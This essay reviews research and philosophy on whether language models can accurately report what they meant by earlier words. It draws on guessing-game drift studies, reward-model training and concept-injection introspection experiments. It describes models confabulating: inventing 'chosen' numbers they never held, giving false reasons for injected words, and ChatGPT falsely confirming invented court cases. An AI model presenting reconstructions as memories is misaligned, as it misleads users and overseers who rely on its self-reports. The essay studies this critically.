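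Comșa and Shanahan thought that the six steps in Gemini's account of writing the poem were "most likely a complete fabrication", but the work on planned rhymes shows that at least one model represents a rhyme word before it writes the line leading up to it. If Gemini did the same, the step about choosing a rhyme scheme was more accurate than they supposed. It still wouldn't be introspective by their definition, because the poem rhymes in pairs and the model could have described the scheme by reading it.

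They also note that any model can continue another model's transcript as if it had written it, so in a conversation with several turns it is unclear whether a report about an earlier turn comes from whatever produced that turn. To reduce this problem, they asked for the text and the self-description in a single response. The developer's question comes several messages after the warning, so the problem applies there. It matters less if the same model is still answering, since that model computes the same activations from the same text.

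### What training rewards

In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. That text includes many authors, interviewees and forum users explaining what they meant. When one of them writes "by scale I meant the number of users", the model learns to predict what that person would say about their own wording, not the model's. Training compares the model's prediction with the person's next word, but not with anything in the model's own activations.

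Later stages do train the model on its own answers, but usually judge them from the outside. In one standard method, people choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Wu gives the quantity that this training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Here x is the conversation, r is the score, and σ is a function that turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The score depends only on the conversation and the answer. Suppose two models both reply "the number of users" in the same conversation, but one had represented users when it wrote "scale" and the other had represented data. Both replies receive the same score, though only the first model has reported its earlier state correctly.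 A person who compares "I meant the number of users" with "I can't tell which I meant" will probably prefer the former because it is more helpful.

So ordinary training would produce plausible explanations whether or not they were grounded, but this does not show that they are ungrounded. In human writing, what someone later says they meant usually depends on what they had in mind earlier, and the earlier text contains clues to it. A model will predict the later explanation better if it works out the likely meaning of an ambiguous sentence as it reads and keeps the result available. If it does the same with its own sentences, its reports could come to depend on its earlier states even though training never checked those reports.

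### A reconstruction can be right

The job-applicant study showed that people can be right for the wrong reason. The readers' reports about intelligence were almost perfectly accurate, but so were the guesses of observers who had not read the file. Common knowledge about what makes someone seem intelligent happened to be correct in this case.

Models can be right in the same way. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six leading models tried to identify the answer a teenager had written, then explained their choices after learning the truth. One model used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, sometimes saying it had treated enthusiasm for sport or a grammatical slip as a sign of youth. The bias also affected this model most. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the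 process behind the judgement. Yet this model's diagnosis may well have been correct, even though anyone who knew the right answer and could see the wrong one might have offered it.

A model explaining what it meant by "scale" can be right about what its activations represented when it wrote the word, or about the public meaning of the sentence, which is what a competent reader would take it to say in that conversation. If the developer had mentioned 40,000 subscribers and said nothing about the size of the records, "the number of users" is the best reading. A model that infers this from the transcript is right about the public meaning, even if its activations had favoured the amount of data when it wrote the word. The public meaning is often all the developer needs, for instance to explain the warning to colleagues who will read the same sentence.

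Sarkar similarly argues that someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and would gain little from an account of how the model produced it. Sarkar would let models keep justifying and evaluating their earlier answers, as long as they first said they could not explain their own behaviour.

A reconstruction becomes a confabulation when the model presents it as a memory it does not have. If the model says, "Given your 40,000 subscribers, the most natural reading is the number of users," the developer can see the basis for the answer and object that the database also holds twenty years of records. The developer cannot see that basis if the model says, "I was thinking of the number of users," and has nothing to object to, since people do not normally dispute what others say they were thinking.

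It also makes the answer look like independent evidence. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that they were real. The developer can make the same mistake about what the model meant. If they already suspect that "scale" refers to users, they will take "I was thinking of the number of users" as confirmation from the only source that could know. But if the model inferred this from the same remark about subscribers that made the developer suspect it, the developer has counted one piece of evidence twice.

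## The view that there was no settled meaning to report

A model's answer about "scale" can be right or wrong about its earlier state only if that state favoured one reading, and it may have favoured none. Guessing games give the clearest examples, because the model writes at the start that it has made a choice, but nobody can find one.

### A secret object that nobody chose

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. A person might think of a teapot and answer every question about it. They argue that a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It makes each answer fit the earlier ones, so the range of possible objects shrinks. When the guesser gives up, the model names one of the objects that remain.

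The test uses the button that regenerates a chatbot's last reply. If the guesser asks what the object is and then regenerates the answer, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned this idea into a classroom activity with ten questions. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that its object was man-made and relatively small, and the game ended at "lamp". The player then asked the size question again 16 times with the same history, and the model answered yes 14 times and no twice. When the player continued from one of the "no" answers, the game ended at "car". The model doesn't pick an object at the beginning, though teachers who tried the activity often asked how it chooses one. The instructions stated that the model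 was thinking of an object, but neither they nor the software specified any.

Reruns are better at ruling out an earlier choice than at confirming one. If the model names different objects, its state before the answer probably did not fix any of them. If it names a lamp every time, the reason may only be that lamps are a popular answer.

Shkolnikov reaches a similar conclusion from the way models compute. Suppose a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contains the same text up to that point, so the model is in the same state each time. If it later says 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE". The model could still have made the same choice in every run, but then its later answers should agree, and in Shkolnikov's tests they were spread across all ten options.

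Models rarely admit that they had no settled meaning. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five number-guessing games in which ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number. When asked for it, ChatGPT invented one in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. The paper considers "forgotten" the more honest reply, although there had been nothing to forget, and argues that the model should admit the problem before the first guess.

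*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a franker reply, in which the model told the player that no secret word existed and that it had judged each letter by whether some word would still fit the board. This agrees with Shanahan and colleagues' description, but the model could have put together this account of its own past processing from general knowledge about language models. In the same reply, the model explained that it had no hidden memory and then offered to "mentally" lock in a word for the rest of the game.

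### Rerunning the question about "scale"

The developer can run the same test by regenerating the answer to "what did you mean by 'scale'?" ten times. If six answers are "the number of users" and four are "the amount of data", the model's state when it wrote the word did not determine the answer, which asking once would not have revealed. Ten identical answers would be harder to interpret, because the remark about 40,000 subscribers could by itself produce them all.

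The games differ from the migration advice because a secret object has to be an arbitrary choice, as nothing in the instructions favours a teapot over a kettle. A reading of "scale", however, can come from the facts of the conversation. Tufino's students raised a related point when they asked why a model that can't hold on to an object still solves textbook physics problems reliably. Tufino answers that a physics problem leaves very few acceptable continuations, while "I am thinking of an object" leaves a great many.

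The migration conversation could resemble either. If the developer had discussed only subscribers, the model might have settled on users before it wrote "scale". If the developer had given no figures, the model would have been in much the same position as in twenty questions. Models sometimes represent a rhyme word before they write it, so they can settle on something in advance.

### Asking after every turn

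Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how often a model's supposed choice changes during a game. They gave a model a list of ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model for the chosen number's position in the list, from 0 to 9. The main game continued without this exchange, so the model never saw its side answers. In another version, the model chose from ten named entities instead of numbers.

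The drift rate is the number of times the side answer changed, divided by the number of turns. The table gives it in percent.

| Model | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 33 |

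Most of the models changed their answer at least once in every dialogue. Seed-1.6 did so in 94 to 100 percent of dialogues, depending on the game and on whether it reasoned first. Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 for all but some of the reasoning models, including Claude, where they could not. The main difference between one side question and the next was that the conversation had grown by a question and an answer.

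GPT-4o's yes/no answers never contradicted one another in either version of the game, but its side answer changed in 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with entities. Similarly, a model could give consistent advice about a migration without having a single reading of "scale".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drift rate of 100 percent is odd. A model that picked a new number at random each time would repeat itself about once in ten turns, so its drift rate would be about 90 percent. Claude's number changed every time, which suggests some regular pattern in how it answered the side question. Luo and colleagues left Claude's results for future work.

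They also tried to train drift away in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, using 1,009 dialogues. Training minimised this quantity, added up over the turns:

loss = α × KL(side-answer probabilities now ‖ probabilities at the first side question) + β × cross-entropy

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for the ten positions have moved from their initial values. The cross-entropy term is the ordinary training loss, applied to the side answers. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

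| Training | Drift rate | Dialogues with any change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 76% |
| KL only | 14% | 95% |
| Both | 14% | 95% |

The KL term cut the drift rate by more than half, though nearly every dialogue still contained a change. Used alone, it did not improve the visible game, where the model's yes/no answers contradicted one another in every dialogue, as they had before training.

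This training rewards a model for repeating its first side answer, whether or not that answer described a real choice. If developers trained a model this way on questions like "what did you mean?", its answers would probably become more consistent, but not necessarily more likely to describe a real choice.

### What the drift measures

The experiment used older models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct from 2024 and the others from 2025. Shkolnikov ran a similar game on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and found similar drift. Luo and colleagues treat each side answer as a reading of what the model believes at that moment, so a changed answer means a changed belief. But Shkolnikov argues that there was no choice to change, and that each side question makes the model produce an answer, which can differ as the conversation gets longer.

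To test this, Shkolnikov put a choice into the instructions: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9 percent of the probability, and drift almost disappeared. In another version, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option by random sampling and left the pick in the conversation. Later answers agreed with it about 99 percent of the time. When asked why they had chosen an option, the models justified whichever one the conversation contained. If the instructions had also supplied a reason, such as that the number was even, the models gave that reason.

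In Luo and colleagues' setup, the side question required the model to ignore its other instructions and name its choice. Shkolnikov found that this kind of wording affected the answers mainly when the conversation contained no choice. Some of the drift may therefore come from how the question was worded. But if a model's answer depends on the wording, it is probably not reporting a stored choice.

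However, Shkolnikov's stable choices were all written in the text, so they show that a model can reread a choice, but not whether it can keep one in its activations alone. Neither study examined activations, so a model may have favoured one option without this being evident from its answers.

Writing the choice down seems to make a difference. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty questions with three to five objects and state the selected object at every turn in a separate field, which stayed in the conversation. Before the final question, the researchers made one copy of the conversation for each remaining object and asked in each copy whether that object was the selected one. In games without any threat, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3-235B never answered no in every copy. This is a weaker test than Luo and colleagues', because a model could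 pass it by saying yes to two different objects. Still, both studies tested GPT-4o, and only this one let it reread its choice.

Reasoning can serve the same purpose if the model can still read it later, as many current models can. Like some other older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cannot do this by default, so any number it chose in its reasoning would probably have been gone by the next question. The guessing games are therefore a better comparison for a model that wrote the warning about "scale" without reasoning first.

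### The argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further than the guessing games do. They argue that a model's words have no literal meaning at all:

1. What a speaker says with an ambiguous or context-dependent word depends on the speaker's intentions, and the same is ultimately true of every word.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

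To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the sports bat, and on that reading she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that she is wrong, because she meant the animal.

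Their second example is "Malik is quite tall." Malik is five and 130 centimetres tall, and the average for his age is between 102 and 109. The sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general. When Sita says it, her intention supplies the comparison. If a model produced the same sentence and nothing in the conversation supplied a comparison, there would be no fact about what it had said. "Mostly fine" raises the same problem, because a loss of records that is minor for a shop's mailing list could be a disaster for a hospital.

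They then extend the argument to words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context. A string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, and even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. Something has to connect the speaker's words to one set of conventions, and they think the speaker's intentions do this too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require an intention to be a conscious plan, though requiring this would make the second premise easy to defend. On their account, Sita has an implicit intention if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that models lack even implicit intentions because a model's software converts "bat" to the same number whichever meaning it has, training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and the choice of each word is partly random.

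The point about numbers holds only at the start of the computation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that training pushes a model's activations for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" are nearby and in another when words like "din" are. They cite evidence that models distinguish and select word senses in this way. If a representation of the amount of data caused a model to write "scale", that would be close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. They could reply that the representation captures only statistics about tokens, not anything about data. The blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that people have intentions even though a description of their firing neurons doesn't mention intentions either.

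### Replies from deference and conceptual role

Some philosophers think that models can borrow meanings from the people who wrote their training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024). Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing true about Peano, but her claim is still about him because she got the name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words from a community of speakers in the same way.

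Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also requires the intention to use it as others do. Philosophers remain divided over names. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls a similar argument by Steffen Koch needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models belong to the chains of use that connect human speakers to the person or thing named, but holds that the models' sentences can be true or false.

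Even if deference works for names, it can't settle what "scale" meant. English speakers use the word for numbers of users and for amounts of data, so a model that borrowed it from them would have borrowed both uses.

Another reply, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply to models, holds that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A and infers B from "A and B", means by "and" what everyone else does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern if its output is on only when both inputs are on. They argue that the pattern represents a logical "and" only if A and B already stand for claims that can be true or false.

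This reply is more useful than deference in the case of "scale". The model wrote only that scale "could be an issue", which fits either reading. If it had also recommended checking the disk space, that would have suggested "scale" referred to data.

### Public meaning without one reading

Stone and Stojnić reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. They argue that conventions give words their meaning, even when a human speaker intends something else. Someone who means to talk about cats but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false about rats, because the slip doesn't change what "rats" means.

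In a longer example, Dr. X wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He points at Room 9, looks at his watch and tells the nurse that "she" should have it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

This seems to conflict with the case of Sita and the bat, where the speaker's intention appeared to determine the meaning. Both judgements are reasonable if what the words said and what the speaker had in mind are separate questions. Stone and Stojnić use this distinction themselves, and they leave open whether a model means anything by its words.

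The distinction also shows that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is stronger than the developer's case requires. "Scale could be an issue" can have an ordinary public meaning, roughly that the size of something in the migration may cause trouble. The warning would be correct whether the users or the data caused the trouble, but there may still be no fact about which of them the model meant.

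Stone and Stojnić's theory allows for an utterance with no settled meaning. In their example "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling and Stanley if she was joining in. On their theory, conventions connect each reading to a different relation between the two halves of the sentence. The sentence doesn't settle which relation holds, and the context may not either.

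This weaker conclusion also applies to people, such as the manager who had not yet decided what was needed when asking for someone to look into the Henderson account.

It also suggests how to read the warning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend giving a model's words whichever interpretation is likely to teach the reader most. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions a bat, "bat" obviously means the animal. For the developer, the most useful interpretation of "scale" covers both users and data. Checking the disk space as well as the traffic takes little time and may prevent a failed migration.

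### A clarification as a commitment

Even if the model had no particular meaning in mind when it wrote the warning, its later answer can give the warning one. The philosopher Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes conversation as a practice in which people keep track of one another's commitments. Someone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it and to accept what follows from it, and gives others permission to rely on it. On this view, "I meant the number of users" changes what the warning counts as meaning. If the model later says that traffic was never a concern, it has to withdraw the clarification or explain the contradiction.

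Models can do at least part of this. In Shkolnikov's experiments, they nearly always stood by a choice once it was in the conversation, and a clarification is there as soon as the model gives it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether meaning something requires a mental event. In an example from *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person asks another to show the children a game, and the second person teaches them to gamble with dice. The first can properly object, "I didn't mean that sort of game," even if dice never crossed their mind when they made the request.

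Wittgenstein also describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly but writes 1004 after 1000. The teacher says he meant the pupil to write 1002. Wittgenstein suggests that this means something like "if you had asked me then, I would have said 1002." The teacher's claim can be true even though he never thought about that step.

With a model, anyone who can copy the conversation can check such a claim. The developer could go back to the point just after the warning and ask many times what "scale" means. If the model said "users" in 95 of 100 runs, "I meant users" would be nearly as true as the teacher's claim. Wittgenstein's version is about what the speaker would have said if asked, so Shkolnikov's objection that asking changes the model's state doesn't matter here. Luo and colleagues used side branches to do much the same for secret numbers, and there was usually no stable answer.

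In "First Person Authority" (1984), Donald Davidson gives a reason to believe speakers about their own meaning. Listeners have to work out from evidence what a speaker's words mean, but the speaker doesn't. What the words mean depends on how the speaker regularly uses them, so the speaker can't be wrong about their meaning most of the time. Listeners have to assume this to interpret the speaker at all.

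Davidson's argument gives little support to the model's answer about "scale". It concerns what speakers mean by their words in general, and a model can use "scale" correctly in both senses. Its regular use of the word doesn't show which sense it meant several messages ago.

Treating a clarification as a commitment explains how a model can answer immediately and usefully without remembering anything, and it gives the developer a definite claim to question. But the commitment is weak. As anotherpanacea notes, a court can sanction a lawyer who cites an invented case, while the chatbot that invented it has no professional standing to lose. A new chat also may not contain the clarification.

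This view also leaves the developer's question unanswered if the developer is asking what the model actually meant at the time. Suppose the model wrote "scale" because its activations represented twenty years of records and a slow copy, and it later said it had meant the number of users. It can stand by that answer and help plan the traffic tests, but the answer is false about the past and hides the danger that prompted the warning.

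In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which Shkolnikov cites, Davidson distinguishes a reason that merely justifies an action from the reason for which someone acted, which must have helped to cause the action. The number of users would justify a warning about "scale", but whether it led the model to write the word depends on what happened inside the model at the time, and no later commitment by the model can change that.

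## Does the answer depend on the state before the words?

Researchers can test whether a model's account of its words is grounded by changing its earlier state and leaving the transcript alone. The usual method is concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to the model's internal state. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

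bread pattern = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Adding a larger multiple of the pattern makes the injection stronger. An injection that is too weak has no visible effect, while one that is too strong makes the model talk only about bread or produce garbled text.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to the developer's question. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

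The model could have worked this out in two ways. It could have reread the sentence and inferred, as any reader could, that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or it could have used the prediction it computed just before the reply, which gave other words a higher probability. To distinguish the two, Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted reply. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now described fewer of the inserted words as accidental and described some of them as its own.

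Lindsey measured this with 50 random sentence-word pairs. The apology rate was the share of trials in which the model said the word was accidental, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Trials in which the model said it had intended the word and then backtracked did not count as apologies, which somewhat biases the measure toward showing the effect.

Two controls strengthen the result. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect required a matching concept and not just any disturbance. In the other, Lindsey injected the matching pattern after the reply, while the model was reading the question. This did not lower the apology rate, so the effect depends on the "bread" pattern being present before the word, not on activity about bread at the time of the question.

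Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one. At least in these models, the answer to "did you mean to say that?" depends partly on an earlier state. It is less certain that this state was an intention. Injecting "bread" over a sentence could make the model plan to say "bread", or it could make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the reply fits better. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished prediction.

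Passing the test also requires less than answering the developer's question. Lindsey suggests that part of the model compares the reply with what its earlier activations predicted. That comparison could show that "scale" was a likely word after "mostly fine, but" without showing whether it referred to users or data. Naming an injected concept seems to rely on a different mechanism. In Opus 4.1, naming worked best when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but injections there had no effect on apologies. Injections slightly past the halfway point affected apologies most.

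### A grounded claim with an invented reason

When Opus 4.1 accepted the inserted word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. The explanation was false, because Lindsey had picked the word at random and inserted the matching activity into the model. In one published example, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the "bread" example, it recognised that its explanation was bizarre and retreated from it.

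A single reply can therefore combine a grounded claim with a confabulation. Suppose the developer asks whether the model meant to write "scale", and it replies that it did, because it was thinking of peak traffic on Monday mornings. The claim that it meant to write the word may depend on the state that produced the word, while the reason it gives may be only a plausible story. Showing that the claim is grounded doesn't make the reason any more credible.

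People in the choice blindness experiments usually failed to notice that someone had switched their choice. The models usually detected an inserted word, though a random word after an unrelated sentence is easier to spot than a swap between two attractive faces. After Lindsey altered the earlier state, however, Opus 4.1 gave reasons for a word it had not chosen, much as those people gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

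### Asking after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. But the injection continued while the model answered, whereas the developer asks about a state that is several messages old.

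*Latent Introspection* is closer to the developer's case because the injection ended before the question. The researchers injected one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

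With no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how keys and values carry information forward and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. That probability rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

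Other wordings worked without the explanation. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient to you right now", the model's average accuracy on trials with and without an injection was between 68 and 84 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. It did best when the prompt included meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Nobody has found a wording that reliably gets models to report such states, so there is no particular reason to expect "what did you mean?" to do so.

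The model could also answer "no" despite having information that pointed to "yes." The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. If something similar happens with ordinary intentions, a model that tells the developer "I had no particular meaning in mind" could be wrong.

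The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked which one they had injected. Nine equally likely options carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, of uncertainty. Under the best prompt, the model's choice removed 1.66 bits, which is roughly like narrowing nine options down to three. The model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these choices from layer 62, and the information had weakened by the time it reached the output.

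### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model might detect that something has changed inside it and still have to guess what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this happens in injection experiments. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of usable trials and Llama in 32 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer.

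Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and in 75 percent of them it named "apple". The wrong answers were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong answers should have been related to the injected concept, such as "water" for "oceans".

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to affect naming and noticing separately. In the original transcript, the model replies "Ok" to the instructions. When they replaced "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", naming in Qwen improved by up to 18 percentage points and noticing by up to 11. When they injected the concept only while the model read the prompt and not while it answered, it noticed almost as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept far less often. Wrong guesses typically appeared about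 12 words into the answer, and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model seems to have noticed something, been inclined to guess "apple", and named the right concept only if the continuing injection pushed it towards that concept.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may register a real disturbance and then make up its content. This would mean that models are worse at answering the question that matters to the developer. A model that can only notice a mismatch could say whether it meant to write "scale", but it would have to guess what it meant by the word.

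The identification results in *Latent Introspection* seem to contradict this, because the model picked out concepts after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that these results show the effects of an injection persisting, not the model recognising them, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. The distinction matters for a theory of introspection but less for the developer. If leftover activity about data led the model to answer "the amount of data", the answer would be right and depend on the earlier state, even if the model recognised nothing.

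### A bias towards "yes"

An injection may also bias a model towards answering "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. At the most effective setting, its apparent accuracy was 97 percent. They then repeated the injections with control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same setting, the injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards "yes".

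Lindsey had run the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase. In *Latent Introspection*, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with clear answers, but by up to 26 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Lederman and Mahowald found a bias that depended on the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. Even at one of the better settings, in 29 percent of trials Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. The bias is therefore a serious problem for yes/no tests, but it doesn't explain all the positive results.

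Lindsey's prefill test is less exposed to the objection that the injection merely encouraged agreement. If that were all it did, it should also have worked when the injected concept was unrelated to the inserted word, or when the injection came after that word.

Hahami and colleagues also designed tests that a bias towards "yes" could not affect. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked it to pick out that sentence. It was right up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again to cancel out any preference for one position. Accuracy reached 83 percent, against 50 percent by chance. In both tests, the model succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer, which left enough later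 layers to carry the signal to the answer. A meaning that forms in a late layer would be hard to report for the same reason.

### A signal that is easy to find

Locating an altered sentence may not require much insight. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) compares a model's answers with a probe's. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts which sentence was altered from the model's activations just before it answers. The researchers used a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. They injected a pattern four times as large as the model's typical activations.

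| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

When the model's weights were still random, the probe was already right 37 percent of the time. Networks with random weights carried a trace of the altered sentence 256 tokens later, even when nobody had asked about it. An ability that relies on such an obvious trace may not extend to subtler parts of a model's processing. Whatever distinguishes "users" from "data" in an ordinary conversation is probably much subtler than an injection four times the normal size.

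A probe may not be enough to settle the developer's question. Early in training, the activations contained nearly perfect information about the altered sentence, but the model's answers did not use it. Emilio Ferrara, whom Rubin and colleagues cite, also found information about interventions in models whose reports were unreliable. So if a probe detected "users" in the activations at "scale", and the model later said it had meant users, the agreement would not show that the answer came from those activations.

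### Altered activations and odd text

Even when a model detects an injection without any bias towards "yes", it may be responding to strangeness in general. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a condition with unaltered activations and an odd instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." A model that can detect changes to its internal state should be able to distinguish them from strange text.

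The models confused injected thoughts with odd prompts. When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B detected many injections, but also labelled the odd prompts as injected thoughts. With a third option for altered text, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose the injected thought, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B reported almost nothing in either version. *Latent Introspection* got accuracies of 79 to 94 percent from the same Qwen model by adding a document to the prompt, so Qwen's failure may be due to the wording. But it never compared injections with odd text, so it doesn't answer the main objection.

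Singh and colleagues also examined experiments by Ji-An and others, who labelled sentences according to the model's own activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to label more. The models did well, but a simple classifier that used only the model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, did about as well. When Singh and colleagues constructed labels that could not be inferred from a sentence's meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The remark about subscribers creates the same problem in the migration conversation.

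Their last objection is about what "introspection" should mean. They argue that it requires a second-order process, which takes another of the model's own computations as its subject. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. One sign of a second-order process would be that it could fail separately from the computation it tracks, as when a model answers correctly but badly misjudges how likely it is to be right. None of the injection experiments establishes that such a process exists. But the developer needs only for the report to depend on the earlier state, which is possible without meeting this standard.

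### How one model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the process inside Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's computation into features, which are components that respond to particular patterns. Some late features act as gates that push the model to answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". There are hundreds of thousands of these earlier features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and no small group of them is essential.

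The gates matter much more for noticing an injection than for naming it. When the researchers reset the top gates to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are largely separate.

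Macar and colleagues also answer the "yes" objection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and injected the difference between the two concepts' patterns and then its opposite. The model detected both injections in 23 percent of pairs. A single direction that favours "yes" can't produce that result, because if one injection pushed the model towards "yes", its opposite should push it towards "no". Such a direction may still contribute to detection.

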